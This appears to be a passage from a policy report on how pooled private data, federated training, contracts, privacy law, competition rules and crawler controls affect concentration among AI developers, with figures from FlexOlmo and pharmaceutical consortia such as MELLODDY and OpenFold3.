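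FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer.

Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then takes a copy of this model and adds to every layer a second expert that starts out identical to the public one. The owner trains only the new experts and their routing information and freezes everything else. Because all the new experts are trained alongside the same public experts, they are compatible with one another even though they were trained separately. In a test with three closed datasets, leaving out this step lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

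The router normally needs training on everyone's data at once. FlexOlmo instead gives each expert a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the subject of its owner's documents. The owner calculates the first version from a sample of documents and refines it while training the expert. When a token arrives, the router compares it with every vector and selects the four experts that match best. The layer's output is

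y = p₁M₁(x) + p₂M₂(x) + p₃M₃(x) + p₄M₄(x)

where x represents the token, M₁ to M₄ are the selected experts, and the weights p₁ to p₄ add up to 1. A token in an algebra problem might give a weight of 0.6 to the mathematics expert and divide the rest among the experts on educational text, code and general web text. Each new expert has learned only when to take over from the public one, so the router slightly lowers the scores of all the new experts to stop them from taking over too often. Owners can also improve the router by training it on public documents that resemble their private ones.

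To remove a member's data, the group deletes that member's expert and vector. No other part of the model has learned from the data, so the removal is complete and needs no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert on news, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. A former member of a data cooperative could therefore withdraw their data from future uses of the model as well as from future sales. But anyone who has already downloaded the expert can keep using it.

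### What FlexOlmo's members would gain

Shi and colleagues tested the design on seven datasets that stood in for closed ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The full model had 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active for any one token. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41%, although 52.4 is 24% higher than 42.4. The full model also scored 10.1% higher than the best earlier method of merging separately trained models.

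The smaller test, with mathematics, code and educational text, compared FlexOlmo with more alternatives:

| Method | How it combines the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Uses only public text | 36.9 |
| BTX | Builds a mixture of experts from separate models, then trains it on public text | 40.0 |
| Prompt-based routing | Another language model picks one specialist for each question | 40.8 |
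| Model soup | Averages the parameters of the separate models | 42.2 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | Averages the separate models' predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | Routes each token among separately trained experts | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted training, same computing power | Trains on half of the combined data | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted training, double the computing power | Trains on all of the combined data | 51.5 |

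The comparison with BTX is somewhat unfair, because BTX was designed for a final round of training on everyone's data, which closed datasets rule out. The last two rows are more informative. With the same computing power, keeping the data apart did not reduce performance. A group that could merge all its data and use twice the computing power would do 3.7 points better.

The gains were uneven, much as one would expect from Prewitt's argument. In the full test, FlexOlmo raised the public model's score on mathematics from 8.2 to 48.5 and on programming from 1.1 to 17.2. On nine general multiple-choice tests, the score rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

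A member deciding whether to join would want to know how the combined model compares with a specialist trained on that member's data alone:

| Closed dataset | Test in its own field | Specialist alone | Combined model | Specialist's score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics problems | 53.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 |
| Code | Programming | 21.0 | 17.2 | 29.5 |
| Creative writing | Writing poems | 67.5 | 62.2 | 31.5 |
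| News | Writing news | 77.7 | 80.7 | 36.4 |
| Academic papers | Scientific literature | 52.0 | 54.3 | 33.8 |

Three of these five owners would have done better in their own field by training alone, but their models would have been worse outside it. The combined model scored 60.4 on general knowledge and the public model scored 55.9, while the specialist models lost much of what the public model had learned. Training the specialists on public text too might have prevented some of this loss. FlexOlmo is therefore most useful to a member who needs one model for many kinds of work. By contrast, hospitals that all hold mammograms could each learn more about their own field from the others, but the experiments did not include a pool of that kind.

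Shi and colleagues also used no truly confidential data, but they measured how much an attacker could recover from 10,000 documents in the mathematics dataset. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and let it try ten times to continue the text. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, 1.6% from the mathematics specialist alone and 0.1% from the public model, which had never seen them. Leaking 70 of 10,000 documents may be tolerable for textbooks but hardly for patients' records. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

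Scale is another limit. In a follow-up test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model trained on 4 trillion tokens. That model had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The result scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model trained with the same computing power, but took 2.5 times as much computing power to run. This shows that the method can improve a better starting model, at least at this size.

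Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid distributing separate experts. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to hide private abilities inside a single published model so that only people with a secret key can use them. However, the largest model in the paper has only 650 million parameters.

### What drug companies gained by pooling

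Drug companies have gone furthest in using federated learning outside the laboratory. They hold decades of valuable measurements and have strong reasons not to show them to competitors. In MELLODDY, ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a shared model to predict what chemical compounds do in the body. They trained it on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, the companies would not even reveal which of their molecules resembled another company's.

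All ten companies benefited slightly. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the shared model closed about 4% of the gap between each company's own model and a perfect score when it predicted whether a compound was active. A company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 would therefore have reached about 0.71. For predictions of how active a compound was, the shared model closed 2% of the gap. The companies' models could also make confident predictions for a wider range of compounds, with a median increase of 12%, which may have been the more useful benefit.

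The protein-structure projects of 2025 and 2026 produced larger gains. A drug usually works by attaching to a protein, and chemists want to know how the two fit together. OpenFold3 is an open-weight model that predicts the fit. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures, of which only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris is a Berlin company that runs federated training for drug companies.

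In October 2025, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined a project that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson had started to fine-tune OpenFold3 on their private structures (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). Together the companies supplied 20,167 structures, about twice as many as the public archive had for drugs. They then tested the model on 1,056 private structures kept out of training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of high-quality predictions of the contact between protein and drug rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The share of cases in which the model placed the drug correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. Boltz-2, a competing public model, made high-quality predictions for about 40% of the structures, according to Inc. Russia.

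These figures compare the shared model with public ones, while MELLODDY's compare its shared model with what each company could do alone, so setting them side by side exaggerates the difference between the projects. Apheris says the shared protein model also beat every model fine-tuned on a single company's data, but the headline gains do not measure that margin. Pooling should still bring a larger benefit here, because each company contributed an average of about 4,000 structures, whereas MELLODDY's members averaged 260 million measurements each and were much further into diminishing returns.

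Two more projects began in September 2026. In AISB Bind, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how tightly a drug attaches to a protein. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* explains that the companies are contributing records of compounds that failed to attach, which researchers can rarely obtain in such numbers. The second project concerns which antibodies a company could manufacture successfully. Tech.eu's *Berlin’s Apheris and Ginkgo bring pharma giants together to train AI* (2026) names AbbVie, argenx, Lundbeck and Takeda as its founding members. AISB Bind expects to have its final models by early 2027, and the antibody project expects to have its first dataset by then.

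### How members are rewarded

None of the Apheris projects sets a price on individual records. Members of the AISB Network own the parameters of the models they help train, and each can adapt its copy privately. Members of the antibody project can train on all 10,000 antibodies without seeing one another's raw sequences, and they still own what they contributed. Outsiders get nothing, which gives them a reason to join and keeps the advantage within the group.

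If every member receives the same model in return for its data, the group doesn't have to negotiate the value of each dataset. But members then have an incentive to contribute as little as they can, because a company that supplies 1,000 structures gets the same model as one that supplies 8,000. The pool's governance rules may therefore need to set minimum contributions.

The American drug company Eli Lilly offers a different bargain through its TuneLab platform. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) describes how Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models in exchange for training those models on their data, which they do not hand over. The smaller companies get tools that they could not have built, but Lilly, one of the largest companies in the industry, runs the platform and benefits from all of their data. Federated learning lets companies keep their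 records, but it does not determine who controls the model.

Even the consortia that own their models consist of a few very large companies. AbbVie belongs to all three of the Apheris projects. Pooling has made these companies less dependent on Google's protein models, but it could leave small biotechnology firms further behind them. A regional group of hospitals could use the same methods, though it would find some of the costs harder to afford.

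### The costs of training together

Computing power was a manageable expense for the five companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3. They used 80 NVIDIA H100 chips for nearly a month, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that comes to about $170,000. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run took about 8 × 10^22 operations, well under a thousandth of the number used in the largest training runs of 2025. The companies needed so little computing power because they were improving a specialised model that others had already trained.

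A larger starting model would cost much more, since federated averaging requires every member to hold and train a complete copy. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes dividing a model into blocks so that each participant trains only one. On a small text model, the method's error was within about 3% of that of ordinary training. The method has not yet been shown to work at the size of a useful general model.

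Communication slows training. Every few minutes, each drug company sent an update of about 2 gigabytes, and the next round could not begin until every update had arrived. Apheris calculates that if one company took 24 seconds longer than the rest each round, it would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds. That is a small delay in a month of training, but if one company's systems had failed, all five would have had to stop. *Fed-SB* (2026) notes that the amount of communication can also rise in proportion to the number of members.

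Newer algorithms let members exchange updates less often, which can reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Start-ups have used them to train models with 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, but so far these models have performed worse than others of their size. The same algorithms help leading developers link their data centres and get round limits on the electricity available at any one site. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they have far more chips and can quickly adopt any method that works for smaller groups.

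Making the records consistent may be the most laborious task. The five drug companies had prepared their structures in different ways, so they had to agree on a format and quality standards. Each then had to check its own data, because none could see the others'. They also needed a way to separate training data from test data without revealing either. Otherwise one company's test data might have included a structure almost identical to one in another's training data, making the model look better than it was.

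Hospitals with different scanners and reporting habits would face similar work. Some projects try to reduce this work. In the antibody project, the American company Ginkgo tests all the antibodies, so every measurement follows the same procedure. AISB Bind instead labels each measurement with the kind of experiment it came from, so that its model can learn to allow for the differences.

### Who will keep releasing open models

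A group that starts from another developer's model depends on that developer's willingness to publish it. The licence for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, the best-known model of how proteins and drugs fit together, rules out commercial use. OpenFold3's licence allows companies to train and adapt it, according to R&D World, so the five companies could build on it. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a more powerful system and kept it entirely to itself, according to Scientific American.

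Kryś and colleagues raise the possibility that companies that now publish their models' parameters will stop. A group could keep using the copies it had already downloaded, but these would soon fall further behind proprietary models. If open releases ended in December 2026, with open models about three months behind by Raschka's figures, and proprietary models kept improving at the same pace, the group's copies would be about 15 months behind a year later.

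Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies fund OpenFold, an open model they need, so that they don't have to depend on Google. A hospital cooperative could hardly afford to do the same for a general language model. Even FlexOlmo's small public model took three days to train on 512 H100 chips, and a model close to the frontier costs thousands of times more.

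## Legal limits on collecting and combining data

A group that trains a model on closed data keeps its advantage only while the leading developers cannot get the same data. The group can protect the data by securing its servers, but once it has to show the data to a supplier, partner or customer, it also needs legal protection. Contract, trade secret and data protection law bind companies of every size, while newer European rules bind only the largest. This difference matters for the concentration of AI power because a rule that applies to everyone may burden a start-up more than it burdens Google.

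### What developers promise their customers

Every business that uses a leading model has a contract with the developer. Dinneen and Vagle warn that developers may learn enough from their customers to replace them, and that the standard contracts are too vague to prevent this. OpenAI promises not to use "Customer Content" to develop or improve its services unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic promises not to train models on it. Both companies define this content as the customer's inputs and the model's outputs, which may leave out metadata and summaries that the developer makes for itself. For example, a developer could turn an employment law firm's drafts into a table of opening offers and final settlements, never show the table to the firm, and argue that it was neither an input nor an output. A promise not to train on customer content may also leave the developer free to use it in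 other ways, such as writing tests for new models.

Customers also cannot reliably detect a breach, because only the developer knows what it trains on. Even if a customer could prove a breach, it might recover little. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's business terms of January 2026 rule out compensation for lost profits and cap other damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the law firm paid £50,000 a year and lost £2 million of business, it could claim at most £50,000 under the contract.

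Buyers with more bargaining power get stronger wording. OpenAI also promises US federal agencies that it will not train any model on their content, except for the agency's own benefit, or use that content for commercial advantage without agreement. Dinneen and Vagle want contracts to list the few things a developer may do with a customer's information and forbid everything else. They would also let companies tell one another, without fear of antitrust law, what terms they have obtained. Developers have tended to improve their offers once customers learned what other customers had received.

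Anthropic's commercial terms still dated from June 2025 when ConductAtlas captured them on 21 October 2026. But a developer can also change how it handles data by attaching conditions to a new model. Dinneen and Vagle give the example of Fable 5, released in June 2026. Customers who required zero data retention could not use it because Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days.

Later events weaken their example. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the model, and that Microsoft restricted its use by staff. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) committed the company to keeping zero data retention available for its own leading models. Anthropic changed course about two weeks later. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards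 with our customers* announced a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, where software checks them for misuse spread over many sessions.

Under the compromise in force in late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30 days' retention as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible customers can have zero retention until they move to the new system, but Anthropic may withdraw this temporary arrangement. Competition between developers therefore gave customers some protection that their contracts did not. The customers who helped design the new system included the largest American banks and a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. A small law firm could hardly have won such a change alone. Zero retention also offers less protection against a developer whose models learn continually.

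### Trade secrets and antitrust law

A customer whose developer broke its promise might sue for misuse of a trade secret. It would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that the secrecy made it valuable. The customer may lose this protection entirely if it gave the information to the developer without a confidentiality clause. It must also identify each secret precisely, which is easier for an alloy recipe than for know-how scattered across thousands of a law firm's corrections. Courts can protect a compilation of ordinary facts, but only if its value comes from secrecy. Dinneen and Vagle suspect that most of the value comes from applying general knowledge to a particular situation.

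If the customer won, a court could order the developer to stop using the secret or to pay royalties. Removing information from a trained model is far harder than deleting it from a database, and Dinneen and Vagle think few judges would order a whole model destroyed over one customer's secret.

American antitrust law offers even less help. The Sherman Act, the main federal statute, stops companies from excluding rivals but not from exploiting customers. When a dominant developer demands the law firm's data as a condition of access, the firm has no claim because the two do not yet compete. When the developer later opens its own legal service, a court will probably welcome the extra competition unless the service threatens to monopolise the market. European law prohibits exploitation by a dominant company, but investigations can take years.

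Dinneen and Vagle suggest a legal duty not to misuse customers' data, modelled on American telecommunications law. Under that law, a telephone company needs a customer's consent before its other businesses can use what it learns from carrying the customer's calls. A similar duty for AI developers would protect firms too small to negotiate such protection themselves. The duty alone would not help anyone detect a breach, so Dinneen and Vagle also want outside auditors and damages high enough to deter misuse.

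### What the GDPR requires of AI developers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects the people whom data describes, whereas contracts and trade secrets mainly protect companies. An organisation that uses people's data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that those people's interests do not outweigh. It must also respect the two limits that Kak asked Congress for: data minimisation and a ban on reusing data for an incompatible purpose ("purpose limitation").

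Suppose a shop recorded phone calls so it could settle complaints and now wants to train AI on them. The shop must consider how closely the two purposes are related, what callers expected, how sensitive the recordings are, what harm could follow and what safeguards it can offer. Training a model to sort complaints would pass this test more easily than training a general model to sell.

Regulators have nevertheless given developers of general models considerable latitude. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can justify training on personal data if the developer shows that the training is necessary and that its interest outweighs the effects on people. The French regulator, CNIL, allows developers that cannot yet list every use of a model to describe its type and main functions instead. It also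 does not treat data minimisation as a ban on very large training sets. Hospitals face a stricter test because health data requires a further justification, such as explicit consent or a research exemption. The records that small groups most want to pool are therefore harder to use lawfully than public social media posts.

Radsch (2024) argued in *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late* that privacy law could reduce the advantage of large companies, and pointed out that X, Meta and LinkedIn had stopped training on data collected from users in Europe. Meta's pause was short. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted, at this preliminary stage, that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts, and Meta went ahead while allowing users to object.

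### The proposal to ease AI training

European lawmakers may soon settle the matter in developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. National governments agreed on their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new article would expressly allow companies to use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already rely on this basis, although its legality has been disputed.

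The privacy group noyb objects that the article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and posts they wrote decades ago. These people would keep their existing right to object to the use of their data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* also reports doubts that the change would help European companies, most of which lack the data and capital to compete with American ones. If the ability to exploit data grows with capital, as Vincent and colleagues suppose, a permission that applies to everyone will benefit the leading developers most.

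Accounts differ on whether the governments would also shrink the range of data the GDPR covers. Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* explains that the Commission wanted a record to count as personal data only for companies that can identify the person. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. noyb, however, expects these changes to put many user IDs and tracking codes outside the law. If noyb is right, companies could train AI on such records with far fewer restrictions.

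*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the governments' position as protecting business secrets and weakening data protection. The position would strengthen companies' control over their data, as Nadella recommends, while reducing individuals' control over theirs. These changes are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the governments and the Commission.

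### What happened to markets after 2018

The GDPR's first years provide the best evidence on how a general privacy law affects competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

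Concentration can rise in this way even if no vendor gains a customer. Suppose that three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 customers. A common index of concentration adds up the squares of their market shares:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If the smallest vendor loses half its customers, the shares become 56%, 33% and 11%. The index rises by 14% to 0.43, although websites use 10% fewer vendors in total.

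Most of the increase in concentration that Johnson and colleagues found came from vendors that use personal data and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. Across the whole market, the fall in vendor use and the rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018. They lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and developers decide to launch them, they estimated that the law reduces app use, and the benefit users get from apps, by about a third in the long run.

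Many of the missing apps would have had few users, but developers can rarely tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successes. The estimate leaves out any gains in privacy. It also relies heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes at the time may explain part of the fall.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) provide firmer evidence on how much data companies use. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, they compared European and American firms using seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. After the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. The European firms behaved as if the law had raised the cost of data by 20% on average.

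Demirer and colleagues also found that data and computing power are strong complements, so a firm with less data has less use for computing power. If this holds for AI training, a leading developer that lost access to data would get less from its data centres. But their study covered business computing in general, so the result is only suggestive for AI.

None of the three studies measured concentration among AI developers. They do show that a general privacy law can make firms use much less data, and that small suppliers may lose more than large ones for at least several months.

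### Whether general rules favour the largest companies

Opponents of general restrictions argue that the largest companies can bear them most easily, partly because some of the costs of complying are fixed. If legal advice and record-keeping cost £200,000 a year, they take up 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends £1 million a year, but only 0.001% of the budget of a company that spends £20 billion.

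Large companies also have more data of their own to fall back on. By Radsch's figures, people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and each second of video amounts to about 30 tokens. That is 28 trillion tokens a year, nearly a tenth of the roughly 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates for all usable public text. Google can use these videos, while YouTube's terms forbid others to download them for training. X likewise gave itself the right to train on its users' posts while banning outsiders from collecting them.

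Companies that arrive late suffer most, because the first developers gathered much of the internet before websites began to block them. Frazier (2024), in *Unlocking AI for All*, expects large developers to absorb the cost of licensing data that they once took for free, but fears that small ones may not survive it. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, for instance, was worth an estimated $250 million. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a working paper on twenty American state privacy laws, also warns that these laws may unintentionally entrench a few dominant holders of data. It does not recommend more competition as the only remedy, because companies that profit from surveillance may compete by watching people more closely.

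Kak and Myers West, in *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, reply that a strong data minimisation rule would curb concentration because it would also restrict what large companies collect from their own users. The vendor study partly fits their argument, since Google and Facebook gained relative to smaller vendors when websites became more cautious about passing data to outsiders. Radsch similarly urges regulators to investigate companies that share data between their own products or quietly change their terms.

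This reply answers the objection about companies' own data better than the one about latecomers. Lawmakers can reduce fixed costs by exempting small organisations from some paperwork, but no limit on future collection can undo what the leading companies have already learnt. To compensate, Frazier would give latecomers access to public data banks. Regulators can also try to remove the benefit of past collection by ordering companies to delete models.

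### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy data they obtained wrongly and the models they built with it. The photo storage company Everalbum used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept pictures from accounts that people had closed. In 2021 the FTC made it delete those pictures and every face recognition model it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. Similar orders followed in 2023 against Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

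Such orders deter companies that might accept a fine if they could keep the model. But all these models were specialised, and much of the Everalbum technology depended on one company's photographs. A leading general model is trained on trillions of tokens, of which the unlawful part might be a thousandth of a per cent. Destroying the model would waste a huge investment and disrupt millions of users, so a regulator or judge would probably look for a milder remedy. Deletion orders therefore threaten a small developer with one main dataset more than a leading developer with thousands.

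A company that kept each source of data in a separate part of its model, as FlexOlmo's members do, could obey a deletion order by removing one part. Regulators would then have less reason to hesitate before issuing such orders, so companies might avoid these designs unless the law required or rewarded their use.

### Limits on combining data across services

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services on which other businesses depend. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds that include 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion in annual EU sales or a market value of €75 billion. The Commission named the first seven gatekeepers in 2023 and 2024: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

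Under Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper needs a person's consent to combine personal data from one of its listed platform services with data from its other services, or to use that data in another service that it provides separately. The rule drew partly on a German case in which the competition authority stopped Facebook from merging users' records with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites without consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2) because it made users either pay for the service or let it combine their data for personalised advertising.

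This limit targets the advantage that the general data protection rules have left largely intact. A start-up with one product has nothing to combine, while Google has data from search, maps, videos and a phone operating system. A second rule in the Act forbids gatekeepers from using the non-public data of businesses on their platforms to compete with those businesses. It followed an investigation into whether Amazon had used sellers' sales figures to plan its own retail business. Dinneen and Vagle regard such use as a small-scale version of the threat from AI developers.

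The Act's reach over AI is limited. Dinneen and Vagle wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had left AI services off the list of regulated platforms. The list does include search engines and virtual assistants, so the Commission might be able to treat some chatbots as one or the other. Even if it doesn't, Article 5(2) can affect a chatbot that receives data from a listed service. For example, if Google's Gemini assistant counts as a separate service, Google would have to ask a person before using their YouTube history to tailor Gemini's answers.

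It is less certain how the Act applies to training. In the 2025 case about Meta's AI, the Cologne court decided that Meta had not combined data in the sense of the Act, because it had put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set without linking any particular user's records across the two services. This reading makes sense for a rule against building profiles of individuals, but it does little to limit concentration, because a model can learn from both services' posts even when those by the same person are not linked. The wording of the ban on using data in a separate service does not require such a link, so that ban could restrict training more than the ban on combining data does.

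Consent is another weakness, because users may agree simply because it is the quickest way past a screen, and the gatekeeper then keeps its advantage. The rule also doesn't cover leading developers that aren't gatekeepers. A company with one very popular chatbot may have little data to combine, yet learn a great deal from users' conversations with the chatbot.

### Keeping data from the leaders alone

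Vincent and colleagues suggest licences that let everyone except the market leaders use a dataset. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already contains a similar restriction. The owner of a connected device can have its data sent to another company of their choice, unless that company is a gatekeeper. The recipient may not pass the data to a gatekeeper either. A farmer can use this right to send a tractor's records to an agricultural cooperative or a start-up, but not to a gatekeeper such as Google.

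The ban on passing data on matters because a contract normally binds only those who sign it. Suppose that 50 hospitals license their scans to 200 small companies and forbid them to pass the scans to the leading developers. If one company does so anyway, the hospitals can sue it, but they may have no contract claim against the developer that now holds a copy. The hospitals could sometimes rely on trade secret law or, in the EU, on a special right that protects databases in which someone has invested heavily. A statute can exclude the developer directly.

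The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) would add another reason to refuse access to data under the Data Act. A manufacturer could withhold trade secrets if it showed a high risk that they would reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection. This might keep some industrial data from foreign AI developers, but the manufacturer could also use the rule to refuse a small competitor. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that broader grounds for refusal could strengthen data holders and increase dependence on large companies.

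Private licences have used similar exclusions. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the model's release to ask Meta for separate permission. Meta wrote this rule to keep its models from its largest competitors, so such a licence can also benefit a very large company.

A limit on users or sales may miss a leading developer that is still young. A data cooperative could instead exclude anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. That would cover the leading developers whatever other businesses they own. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations will also cross a fixed threshold, so the cooperative would have to raise it from time to time.

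Governments can apply the same idea to public data. Frazier proposes data banks open only to qualifying AI start-ups and researchers, perhaps in return for a share of their later income. An independent body might have to run them, since people may not trust a government with so much information. Frazier does not say when a successful start-up should lose access. A start-up that would lose access as soon as it grew might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a leading developer, which would then own any models the start-up had trained.

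The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus includes a milder version, which would let public bodies charge very large companies more than others for the same data. According to Taylor Wessing, the proposal would also bring the rules on reusing public-sector data into a single law. Charging very large companies more is easier to administer than excluding them outright, but a leading developer could pay the higher price.

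### When a court makes the leader share

A US court has required Google to share some of its data, rather than limiting what the company collects or combines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. The payments brought Google more searches, which it used to improve its results. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share part of its search index, and some data on how people use its results, with "qualified competitors". Google did not have to share its advertising data or sell its Chrome browser. Mehta also restricted exclusive deals for distributing Google's products, including its Gemini app. Google appealed in January 2026.

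Such an order can undo an existing advantage, whereas limits on future collection cannot. It also lets Google keep using the data, so the public does not have to accept a worse search engine in the meantime.

But the order was meant to restore competition in search, and the companies best placed to use the data may be powerful themselves. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked in 2024 to use Google's search technology and that Google had refused. If OpenAI qualified, an order against one leading AI developer would strengthen another. That might still reduce concentration by creating two strong competitors instead of one, but it would not necessarily help a hospital cooperative or a small start-up.

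Compulsory sharing also exposes the people whose searches Google recorded. The order therefore requires privacy safeguards before Google shares user data, but stronger safeguards tend to make the data less useful. For example, a record of a search for a rare disease in a small town may be data that a competitor lacks, but it may also identify the person who made the search.

### Data cooperatives in EU law

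The EU has had a legal category for data cooperatives since September 2023, when the Data Governance Act began to apply. Members must be the people the data describes, one-person businesses, or small and medium-sized companies. A cooperative's main aims must include helping members use their rights over data, discussing how others should use the data, and negotiating terms before members consent. The delivery riders in the earlier example could form one, but a group of large drug companies could not.

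The rules are better suited to a cooperative that negotiates over its members' data than to one that trains its own model. A data intermediary may make its members' data available to users but may not use it for other purposes, so the riders would need a separate organisation to train a model. An intermediary must also treat potential users fairly and without discrimination, so the riders might have to justify a licence that excluded only the leading developers. Since people cannot sign away their rights under the GDPR, the cooperative could not take permanent control of a member's personal data, even if that would strengthen its bargaining position.

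The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a looser version of its rules into the Data Act. According to the June draft from the Council of the EU, the present rules are too strict for intermediaries to build a sustainable business. Registration, now compulsory, would become voluntary and serve as a mark of trustworthiness. Intermediaries could offer other services without setting up a separate company, as long as they kept the activities apart. This could make it cheaper for the riders' cooperative to sell analysis as well as access to data. Governments could also support intermediaries financially.

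The draft would exclude a service used only by a closed group of companies that controls its own membership. A pool of private hospitals run this way might therefore be unable to register. It could still operate, since registration would be voluntary, but it would have to win patients' trust without the official label. EDRi argues that compulsory registration gave the label its meaning because it came with enforceable duties. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees have drafted their own changes, including new rules on data intermediation. The 2023 rules remain in force until Parliament and the governments agree.

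## Technical means of enforcing data limits

Legal limits on data do little if nobody can tell whether developers obey them. Data holders can also set technical limits that act when a developer tries to obtain the data, when a model uses it, or after training. Suppose the hospitals in the earlier examples have published 10,000 teaching cases on a website, each with a scan and a radiologist's report, and keep the rest of their archive private. They want medical students to read the cases but don't want AI developers to train on them.

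### Asking crawlers to stay away, or refusing them

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. A site owner can use robots.txt, a public file, to tell specific crawlers which pages they should not copy. The hospitals could name GPTBot, which collects pages for OpenAI, and CCBot, which collects them for Common Crawl, an archive of the web that many AI developers use. They could also add a content signal, a line that permits use of the site for search but not for AI training. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced these signals in 2025.

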